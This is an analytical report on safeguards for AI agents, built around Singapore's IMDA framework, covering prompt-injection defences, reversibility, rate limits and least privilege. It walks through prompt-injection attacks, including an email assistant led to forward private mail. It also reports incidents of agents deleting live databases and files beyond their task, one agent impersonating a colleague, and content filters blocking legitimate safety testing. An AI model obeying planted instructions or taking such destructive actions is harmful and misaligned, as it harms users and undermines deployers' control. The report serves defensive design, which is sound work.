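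The success rate of attacks also depends on how specific the user's request is. PIGuard let through 17% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini when the request specified the action and its details, but 54% when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document required. For three of the system-level defences, including Progent, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request.

Strict limits also reduce task completion most in open-ended work. Ma and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks. Both models they tried completed less than 7% of tasks with Progent, down from 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. They didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive rules for each group of tasks. The benchmark's own paper, *AgentDyn* (2026), reports a similar problem with other defences. With the best of them, agents completed about 80% of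 tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn.

One system-level defence, ROPE, avoided most of this loss. It checks whether sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient, trace back to the user. Several of the researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

Palumbo and colleagues separated the effect of the rule from the effect of enforcing it. They ran two policies in the same monitoring software, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo and a prompt that repeated the user's request:

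- With the prompt alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks.
- With a policy that checks where an action's details came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.
- With a stricter policy that blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of tasks.

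The stricter policy was barely more secure than the other and blocked nearly half of the tasks that the other allowed. If system-level limits make an agent useless, the deployer may have chosen the wrong rule.

In some tests, enforcement has even improved agents' success rates. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on simulated customer service, always with the company's policy in the prompt. Adding a monitor that blocked actions that broke the policy raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer. The agent also received the reason for each block and could often correct itself. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with the monitor.

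The refund agent is a much easier case for system-level limits than OpenClaw. Airlines and shops already have detailed written refund rules that someone can translate into software, but few people have written rules for their personal assistant.

### The Google and Singapore government sandbox

Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA ran trials of computer-use agents for about four months from August 2025. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that checked government websites for faults, tested the safety of chatbots, and helped people apply for social assistance. The agents did much of this work well. For example, the website-checking agent found inactive pages and filler text that the testers had planted.

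The two failures mentioned earlier, agents going to addresses supplied by planted text and agents entering unnecessary personal details, need different limits. Neither CSA nor IMDA gives a failure rate for either.

A system-level limit is well suited to keeping an agent away from unwanted sites. According to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*, apart from the problem with the malicious chatbot, the social-assistance agent occasionally went to other, potentially malicious sites after misreading text on a page as an instruction. A list of permitted sites, enforced by the browser or a proxy, would have blocked those visits. The list would hardly restrict the agent's useful work, because an applicant needs only a few government sites.

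IMDA also suggests prompt design, but that seems weaker here because the model might follow the planted text instead of the prompt. In chatbot testing, the list must include the chatbot under test, so it can't stop the agent from typing something harmful into that chatbot's message box. Keeping confidential data away from the agent would limit the damage.

**Unnecessary personal details** are harder to handle, since the agent sent them to the right website. Software could supply only the data the form asks for, which would work for fixed fields such as income or household size but not for a box where applicants describe their circumstances. A medical diagnosis might be essential to one application and irrelevant to another, and no simple rule can separate the two.

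The testers deliberately gave the agent information that the form didn't need, and real applicants would probably include some too. The agent occasionally assumed that it had to include everything, and an instruction to leave out irrelevant details might correct this. The agent also occasionally asked for confirmation before adding the extra details, but it would be better for the applicant to review the form and for the deployer's software to block submission until the applicant approves.

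Screenshots create a related privacy problem. The agents work from images of the screen, which may include identity numbers or financial details that the task doesn't require. IMDA recommends letting users take over when they enter sensitive data such as passwords. This protects the data only if the software also stops taking screenshots while the user is in control.

In the chatbot tests, by contrast, a limit blocked legitimate work. Early on, the model's default content filters interrupted the testing by rejecting some of the test prompts as potentially harmful. The filters classified those prompts correctly, but a safety test needs harmful prompts. A deployer could relax the filters for the test environment alone and rely on the list of permitted sites to keep the prompts away from anyone else's systems.

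## Reversibility and the area an error can reach

An agent that obeys every limit can still make mistakes. The homeware shop's order system rejects a $400 refund but allows a $90 one for a lamp that arrived intact. The damage from such a mistake depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much else it affects.

IMDA applies reversibility to agents that can change data or systems. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting it set for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email sent to someone outside the organisation. A change may also be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, as a contract or a sale does.

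### Four outcomes of a mistake

These examples differ in what someone would have to do to repair the mistake.

| Outcome | Example at the homeware shop | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can restore the earlier state | The agent overwrites a product description | Put back the saved text | Nothing, if nobody relied on the wrong text |
| A second action can compensate | The agent books a courier for the wrong day | Cancel and book again | A cancellation fee |
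| An obligation to others remains | The agent orders 400 lamps instead of 40 | Ask the supplier to release the shop from the order | A debt, unless the supplier agrees |
| Someone has learned something | The agent emails the customer list to a supplier | None, though the shop can ask the supplier to delete it | The supplier has seen the list |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a similar scale with five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

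1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is responsible for the repair can put that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If the third condition is applied strictly, even the meeting is hard to classify. The agent can move it back, but a client who read the wrong invitation may already have bought a train ticket. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this problem by ignoring notifications that merely accompany a change, though they acknowledge that reviewers may disagree about which ones those are.

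Rating real tools is also difficult. Their draft register covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It classes 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 and were higher for 67.

The same action can also have different outcomes in different settings. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A deployer who marks an action "reversible" should therefore record who would undo it, how, and from which saved copy, so that someone can test the claim.

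### The time available to notice

Most ways of undoing a change expire. According to Railway's *Backups*, the cloud provider Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. A change is therefore reversible in practice only if:

time to notice + time to repair < time until the means of repair expires

Suppose the homeware shop's agent merges two customers' records by mistake, and staff check its work every 14 days. If the shop has only daily backups, every surviving copy may contain the error by the time staff check. A weekly backup would still hold the correct records, but it could be 21 days old. Restoring all of it could erase three weeks of orders, so staff would have to copy only the two customers' records from it.

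A deployer can also delay an action to give people time to notice a mistake. If the shop holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, staff can cancel a wrong one before it goes out. The delay helps only if someone checks the emails during those ten minutes.

### Password resets

Dayos puts password resets in its lowest-risk tier of IT tickets, which IMDA's case study describes as "fully reversible". That is reasonable if an employee has forgotten a password. If the agent sets the wrong one, someone can set another, and the employee loses only a few minutes.

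But an impostor could send the ticket and then confirm the agent's solution. An administrator can later lock the impostor out, but by then the impostor may have read the employee's messages, which is a disclosure, or approved an invoice in the employee's name, which may create an obligation. Because audits happen only every two weeks, the impostor could have the account for that long or longer.

The two cases involve the same technical change and differ only in who asks for it. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to credentials and access rights as hard to recover, which fits the second case better. IMDA doesn't describe how Dayos checks identities, so Dayos's agent may be well protected against this.

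Attackers exploited the same weakness at Meta. Muncaster's *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the company confirmed an AI support tool had failed to verify email addresses during Instagram password resets. The attackers obtained reset links for accounts they didn't own. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) reports that 20,225 accounts were potentially compromised and that the tool skipped the check for six weeks, while criminals sold stolen account names. Even if Meta returned every account, it couldn't undo the exposure of the private messages the hijackers had read.

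*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attack worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. A deployer can require this second proof before any reset. It can also have software send reset links only to contact details already on file, so that the agent never chooses the address. These checks make it much safer to treat a reset as reversible.

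### Deletion with and without a backup

Whether a deletion is reversible depends mostly on what copies exist and whether the agent can reach them. Three incidents from 2026 show the range:

- *Full recovery*: on 4 November, Anthropic's Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude during a task to renumber pages. Baude recovered the files only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.
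- *Partial recovery*: in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, reports the Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
- *No recovery reported*: an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of a TV show weeks before its release. The show can't air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

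The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's *staging* environment, a separate copy for testing changes. It deleted the live database, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. The token gave full access to the company's Railway account. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it judged that deletion would help fix an unrelated problem.

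People who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where the deletion took effect immediately. The backups also appeared to be gone, because Railway stored them with the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

At first, Railway indicated that it couldn't recover the data. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway says it also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovered data came from one of them.

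Several of IMDA's recommended limits were missing. The token violated least privilege, the staging environment didn't isolate the agent from live systems, and no software required human approval before an irreversible action. PocketOS could have restricted the token and kept a backup with another provider, but only Railway could add a delay to its own interface. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay before deletions become final.

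### A thousand edits in a minute

Suppose the homeware shop's agent changes 1,000 prices in a minute and misplaces the decimal point in each. At a minute per price, correcting them by hand would take almost 17 hours. Software could restore the old prices in one step if the shop had saved them.

In the meantime, customers may have bought $120 lamps for $12, and the shop may have to honor those sales. Another program may have emailed the wrong prices to subscribers. Each edit was reversible when the agent made it, but correcting the whole batch now would not undo any such sales or emails.

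IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for people to detect and stop a harmful action in time. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The user had told it to change only a test copy, Cross reports, but a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another directed it to the real project. An isolated copy with no link to the originals would have limited the damage to that copy, even if the agent misidentified the folders.

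### Reducing the area of impact

A deployer can limit how much a mistake affects even when nobody can undo it. IMDA recommends self-contained environments with limited access to networks and data, especially for agents that run code. A coding agent in such an environment can ruin its own copy of a project without affecting the live one, unless the environment contains a token that gives access to the live project, like the one at PocketOS.

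By default, the drug maker MSD confines each agent built into another company's software to that vendor's product. An agent in a scheduling program might move meetings but couldn't edit trial documents stored elsewhere. IMDA explains that vendors test agents within their own products, while actions across several products may be untested. The restriction rules out some useful work, such as updating a document after a meeting changes.

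**Rate limits** restrict how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If nothing else stops the agent, the number of mistakes is roughly:

mistakes = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

Limited to ten deletions a minute, Claude Code would have deleted about 17 files in 103 seconds instead of 48,000. If nobody had noticed, it would still have deleted all 48,000 in a little over three days. A rate limit gives people time to react, so it works best with an alert. It also slows legitimate work. At ten changes a minute, the shop would need 100 minutes to update 1,000 prices, so it might let larger batches run faster once a person has checked them.

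Taking the agent offline in time requires a person or software to act quickly. A person is unlikely to stop a fault that lasts 103 seconds, but software could pause the agent after its tenth deletion. IMDA suggests that deployers halt an agent after a serious alert until a person has reviewed the problem, and that they have fallback arrangements for catastrophic failures.

Those arrangements matter because switching off an agent also stops its useful work. Dayos retired its old ticketing system within 45 days of starting to replace it with the agent, so it needs another way to handle tickets if the agent is offline. IMDA warns that staff who rely on agents may forget how to do critical work by hand. A manager who knows that nobody can take over may hesitate to switch the agent off. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems, such as an order that a customer has paid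 for but the warehouse never received.

Previews let a person catch a mistake before it happens. For OpenClaw, IMDA gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up the folder". The agent should pause, show what it would delete and wait for approval. Deployers should test that it still does this during a long task, and that it behaves properly when the user refuses.

The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified it by a string of letters and numbers, which would have meant little to a hurried reviewer. A useful preview would show that the command deletes the live database and its backups.

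### GovTech's phased rollout

A deployer can also limit an agent's area of impact by introducing it gradually. IMDA suggests controlling who uses the agent first, which tools it has and which systems it can affect. GovTech did all three with its coding assistants.

| | First phase, from October 2025 | Second phase, beginning in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | GovTech's own staff | Developers in other agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
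| Tools | Built-in functions only, no MCP servers | Approved MCP servers, starting with the design tool Figma |
| Systems | Non-critical systems with less access to data | IMDA announces no change |

GovTech began with two assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the first launch, it tested for common problems such as manipulated agents and compromised MCP servers. During the first phase, it set up central logging and gave developers a way to connect to approved MCP servers from a sandbox. Testers then attacked these safeguards to see whether they worked.

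In the first phase, developers had to set up complicated local software before they could use the approved servers, so GovTech replaced most of it with the sandboxes built into the coding tools and a gateway run by the internet company Cloudflare. This probably improves security as well as convenience, because developers have less reason to bypass an approved route that is easy to use.

Staged exposure limits how many people and systems a fault can affect, but it doesn't make any single action safer. An assistant that deletes a project does the same damage to the project's owner in either phase. Success in the first phase also provides little evidence about MCP servers, because the assistants didn't have any. GovTech is therefore right to give MCP access to its own developers first and then repeat the gradual expansion. IMDA doesn't report how many faults GovTech found or what results GovTech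 required before moving to the next phase, so other deployers can copy the sequence but not the thresholds.

### Checkpoints

Researchers are also trying to make more of agents' actions reversible. A *checkpoint* is a saved state to which software can return. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that gives coding agents checkpoints:

1. Each time the model makes a decision, the system records the project's files and the agent's *context*, the text the model is working from.
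2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong.
3. The system restores both the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

In a test on 82 long engineering assignments, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only continue from its current position and 87.8% when it could return to checkpoints. When the system restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no checkpoints, presumably because the agent's context no longer matched its files.

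In one assignment, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it had to preserve. With checkpoints, it restored the state from just before the error, kept its earlier repairs and finished the job. Without them, it recreated the files, but their contents didn't match the originals.

Zhuang and colleagues' system restores only files in the project folder, so it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Revisable by Design* (2026) describes this distinction by representing an agent's state at time t as a pair (Eₜ, Wₜ), where E is what the agent has learned and W is what it has changed in the world, so restoring E leaves W unchanged.

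*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs in the study. In 56, the restored agent would have repeated the same faulty plan or policy.

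### Retries and transactions

A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already taken. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a payment or other change succeeds but the confirmation is lost. Agents running on two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they had otherwise managed. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models also did worse after such faults.

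A standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. For wire transfers, these keys raised the success rate from 65% to 100%. But only three of the twelve workflows used services that recognised the keys, so duplicates across all twelve fell only to 45.4%. As with Railway's deletion delay, the deployer depends on what the other company's software offers.

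*Transactions*, an idea from databases, group several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. When some steps involve other companies, a related method called a *saga* pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems based on this idea. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions in advance, while STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of executed actions to reverse.

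Some steps have no compensating action. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking in which the flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee and nobody can recall the confirmation email. The system should therefore hold back the email until the rest of the booking has succeeded. *Cordon* (2026) similarly delays outside effects until it has checked the whole transaction, and after releasing them it can only compensate for them.

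Undoing one action can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another person's edit follow, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's change worked in all four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

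These methods are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent. According to *EvoUndo* (2026), an early system called GoEX undid actions where possible and otherwise limited the damage they could do.

None of these methods can retrieve leaked information, so a deployer has to prevent leaks. Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of earlier agent runs to test a rule that requires approval when an agent has read data and is about to contact an unapproved destination. It would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every change to data. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the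 simpler rule. The other 11 attacks involved visits to web pages, which the simpler rule treats as reading even though they can leak data.

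## How the advice compares with established least-privilege practice

IMDA takes its access rules almost unchanged from ordinary computer security. They include giving each agent its own identity, granting only the access its task needs, setting an end to that access and keeping records. IMDA adds limits on how an agent uses its access, but gives less guidance than security standards do on maintaining permissions after launch.

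NIST's catalogue of controls, which includes least privilege, describes practice from before AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand wrote together, gives detailed advice specific to agents. NCSC-NZ's announcement, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), dates the advice to 1 May, 19 days before version 1.5 of IMDA's framework.

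| Point | Security standards and joint guidance | IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of access | The minimum the task needs | The same |
| Identity | A separate one for each user or program | The same, plus a record of whether the agent acts independently or for someone |
| Logs | Record the use of powerful permissions and protect the record | Much the same |
| Expiry | Credentials end when the job does | Authority lasts for a limited time or session, with no length given |
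| Review of permissions | Regular, at an interval the organisation sets | A central list and removal of unneeded identities, with no schedule |
| Moment of checking | Every request | No general rule |
| Freedom to decide | Outside least privilege | Fixed procedures and human approval |
| Suitability of the task | Outside least privilege | Weigh the risk against the benefit first |

The limits on autonomy go beyond least privilege, but they aren't unique to IMDA. The six agencies also recommend human approval and a gradual increase in autonomy.

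### Permission and judgment

Least privilege limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still make mistakes with the permissions it needs. The homeware shop's agent needs permission to make refunds, so it can also refund a customer whose lamp arrived intact. Removing the permission would prevent that mistake but would also stop the agent from doing its job.

Misuse of granted permissions mattered less for older software. A conventional payroll program could pay everyone twice, but its code determines what it pays, and testers can check that code. An agent with the same permissions decides what to do each time, based partly on text it has just read.

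The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Managing updates may well be part of its job, so least privilege wouldn't necessarily remove that permission. Either a fixed update schedule or an approval step before the agent can disable anything would prevent the problem, and both are limits on autonomy in IMDA's sense.

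OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls its version of this idea *least agency*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the definition as granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". The principle belongs to a list of ten risks that *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced in December 2025. The list separates privilege abuse, such as an agent using leaked credentials to exceed its intended scope, from tool misuse, where an agent does damage with a legitimate tool. Least privilege directly addresses privilege abuse but helps less with tool misuse, because the agent is supposed to have the tool.

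IMDA lists OWASP's Top 10 as a resource but doesn't use its term "least agency", and IMDA's advice is a little less strict. IMDA wants autonomy to depend on risk, so an agent that summarises internal meetings could have a fair amount of autonomy. Least agency, read literally, would require a reason for any autonomy, even on a harmless task.

The minimum autonomy an agent needs is also harder to find than the minimum access. A deployer can remove a permission and test whether the agent can still do its task. But if the deployer restricts its autonomy, the agent may still finish its tasks while handling unusual cases slightly worse, and someone has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

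Permission checks can replace some of the agent's judgments. If the shop's warehouse scans returned goods, the order system can block a refund until the scan arrives. The agent then no longer has to decide whether the lamp came back, though it still has to decide whether a scratch is bad enough for a discount. It makes sense to turn as many decisions as possible into checks like the warehouse scan, and to use procedures and human approval for the rest.

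### Permissions that are dangerous together

A deployer who reviews permissions one at a time can approve each for a good reason and still end up with a dangerous agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives two reasons. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve other people's requests for it. An agent may also influence other agents, in which case what it can do depends partly on their permissions.

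Checking every combination is impractical. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) simplifies the problem by sorting what an agent can do into three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta drew on a similar rule for the Chromium browser and on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege proposal bans essentially the same combination.

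Meta's main example is an email assistant that summarises new messages, looks through old ones for context and sends replies. An attacker could use it to steal a user's mail:

1. The attacker sends a spam email containing an instruction to collect the user's private messages and forward them.
2. The assistant reads the email in order to summarise it, and follows the instruction.
3. It searches the inbox and gathers the messages.
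4. It emails them to the attacker.

The assistant needs all of these permissions for its normal work, so least privilege gives the user no reason to remove any of them, even though removing any one of the three properties would prevent the attack.

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Read only mail from trusted senders | The instruction never reaches the assistant | No summaries of mail from new contacts |
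| Keep private mail out of reach, as in a test account | The assistant has nothing worth stealing | Most of the assistant's usefulness |
| Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The messages don't reach the attacker | Extra work, mainly for new recipients |

Restricting what the assistant sends is probably the best choice for most people, because they still get the summaries and most of their replies go to people they know. It depends on the user reading the drafts. Meta acknowledges that someone may confirm a warning blindly, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a dangerous command. But a draft is easier to judge than a command, and a user who looks at it at all will probably notice that it contains private messages and is addressed to a stranger.

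An agent can also change properties partway through a session, but only in one direction. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data, then loses its means of communication and gains access to internal systems. Any planted instruction may still be in the text the model is working from, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

Splitting the work between agents doesn't automatically help. Suppose one agent reads strangers' emails and passes summaries to another, which has access to private data and can send mail. Neither agent has all three properties (exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to send data out), but an instruction planted in an email could still reach the second agent through the summary. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages, such as function calls with defined fields, instead of free text.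 If the first agent can pass on only a sender's name and a proposed meeting time, it is much harder for an attacker to get an instruction through.

The Rule of Two deals with attackers rather than mistakes. It permitted the agent that deleted PocketOS's database to both access a sensitive system and change it, and none of the accounts mentions a planted instruction. Least privilege would have prevented the deletion by giving the agent a narrower token. However, least privilege permits the email assistant's dangerous combination, which the Rule of Two forbids. Meta accordingly describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

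### Combinations in IMDA's risk assessment

IMDA's ten risk factors include all of Meta's properties: exposure to outside content, access to sensitive data and the scope of the agent's actions. A deployer rates each one separately, and nothing in the list indicates that the risk is much greater when they are combined.

Counting high ratings could therefore mislead. The email assistant might rate high on five factors. An internal finance agent that never reads outside text might rate high on six, because it handles money, sees sensitive data, has many tools, makes irreversible payments, uses its own judgment and does complex work. The finance agent could well do more damage by mistake, but a stranger would find it far easier to steal from the email assistant.

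The system complexity factor does mention combinations, but IMDA's example is a complex task with greater autonomy, and IMDA is concerned about unpredictable behaviour. Its example of lower risk is a single agent working through a sequence of steps, which is a fair description of the email assistant.

Threat modelling and taint tracing should both catch the problem. But IMDA presents taint tracing as a method for very complex systems, so a deployer could reasonably skip it for one assistant with a few permissions. IMDA mentions Meta's rule only in an annex of further reading.

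A deployer can therefore detect dangerous combinations by using IMDA's full method, but probably not by using the factor list alone. The deployer could fix this by adding Meta's three properties to the assessment as yes-or-no questions. If all three answers were yes, the deployer would need to redesign the agent or supervise it, regardless of its other ratings.

### Reviews, expiry and audits

In an *access review*, someone checks whether each permission is still necessary and removes those that aren't. NIST's optional control for these reviews requires an organisation to specify how often it will do them. IMDA recommends regularly auditing agents and removing identities that are no longer needed, but it doesn't ask for a scheduled check of each agent's permissions.

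IMDA's triggers for reassessment, such as a new model or unusual behaviour, don't fully replace scheduled reviews, because permissions often become unnecessary without any trigger occurring. An agent that needed write access for a single data transfer might keep it for years because nothing goes wrong and nobody has a reason to check its permissions.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more specific about upkeep. Among other things, they recommend that:

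- credentials expire when the job is complete, and any extra rights end as soon as the subtask does
- organisations periodically compare their register of approved agents with the agents actually running
- organisations log changes to privileges and audit them regularly
- a central service checks authorisation for every request
- agents can't change their own privileges, and requests to delete logs wait for a person's approval

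One of their scenarios shows why the timing of authorisation checks matters. An organisation adds another company's scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the earlier authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on each request could have stopped the attack at the first account function.

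IMDA's rule that authority should be "time- or session-bound" allows very different expiry times. A 30-day token meets it even if the job takes 20 minutes, and anyone who steals that token could have access for up to 2,160 times as long as the agent needed. CSA is more exact in its advice on OpenClaw, telling organisations to use short-lived tokens and to replace credentials both regularly and after unusual behaviour or the disclosure of a new vulnerability.

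Even the more detailed guidance gives few numbers. NIST leaves the interval between reviews to the organisation, and the six agencies mostly write "regularly" or "periodically". NIST and the agencies give deployers a better list of maintenance tasks than IMDA does, but deployers still have to decide how often to do them.

The six agencies are also stricter than IMDA about what agents should do. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA's good examples include more sensitive uses, such as Terminal 3's payroll agent, OCBC's analysis of clients' wealth and recruitment agents from the software company X0PA. IMDA's approach is to restrict such agents and keep people in charge of the important decisions.

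The joint guidance isn't entirely consistent on this point. It also recommends that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would hardly be necessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk work. Perhaps it was written in the expectation that many organisations would go further than it advises. In a follow-up on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to balance innovation with security and to consider live monitoring and ways of halting an agent.

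NIST has not yet settled how its rules apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources.

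NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The centre plans to write a practice guide with worked examples, which would give deployers the kind of detail that IMDA's framework lacks.

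### Whether least privilege suits general-purpose agents

Least privilege works best when someone can say in advance what a program needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) uses the example of Android, which isolates each app's files from other apps. A torch app has one purpose and doesn't need the user's photos. But people want a general-purpose assistant partly for tasks they haven't thought of yet.

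*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* attributes an agent's value to its flexibility, which tempts developers to provide many tools and credentials from the start. Critics can therefore argue that narrow permissions remove the main reason for having such an agent. According to *Systems Security Foundations*, current methods of fine-grained control suit agents with well-defined tools, but not those that operate a computer, browser or phone. These methods also do not determine what the policy should be.

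Supporters reply that flexibility makes the limits more necessary, since agents such as OpenClaw move from step to step without asking for permission again. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that least privilege preserves their usefulness, because a user can let an agent keep working if its access stays limited even when it misunderstands the request. *Systems Security Foundations*, though it questions current methods, also concludes that least privilege is necessary against prompt injection, alongside defences that separate instructions from data.

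The advice and established least-privilege practice are closer if permissions belong to a task instead of to the agent. Over a month, an assistant may need a user's calendar, bank records and code, but it rarely needs all of them at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this approach, with access that changes with the task and explicit authorisation for any increase. Under its division of work, developers tie permissions to tasks, deployers decide when an agent needs fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms provide isolated environments. A deployer who buys a finished product can do only part of this alone.

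That still leaves the difficulty of working out what each new task requires. Some tasks also really do need broad access all at once.

Stability Solutions uses 26 internal agents to coordinate work across the company. IMDA reports that the agents also write code, resolve network problems and act as personal assistants. They can therefore see private data and make changes.

The Rule of Two allows this as long as the agents don't process untrusted text. Stability seems to reason similarly. It considered its first public agent, Howard, riskier because outsiders could compromise it. But internal agents can also come across outsiders' text, for example in a customer's email or on a web page that someone in marketing asks them to read. IMDA doesn't describe how Stability keeps such text away from them.

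Howard has much tighter limits. It draws its answers from a special dataset, and employees check outsiders' messages before they reach the agent. Stability also gives it explicit guardrails and a defined personality to make it less likely to reveal secrets. These measures restrict both untrusted input and private data, so Howard should be fairly safe even though it responds to outsiders.

Stability expects to stop checking messages by hand as Howard becomes more reliable. The internal agents choose the dataset, and if one of them included a confidential document by mistake, a visitor could obtain it by asking the right question once nobody was checking messages. A person should probably check the dataset before the company removes the check on messages. The company would also have to keep Howard's conversations away from the internal agents, which have the widest access, because those conversations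 include text from strangers.

Wide internal access also carries risks when no outsider is involved, because employees could learn things from the agents that they have no right to know. Stability has many separate agents. CSA advises dividing work this way for OpenClaw, but it gives much less protection if the agents share most of their information.

### Evidence on adoption

There are few independent figures on how many organisations apply least privilege to their agents. Parkinson and colleagues write that organisations rarely achieve it, but the figures they cite cover accounts and automated workflows in general, or the tools models choose in simulations, rather than the access companies give their agents.

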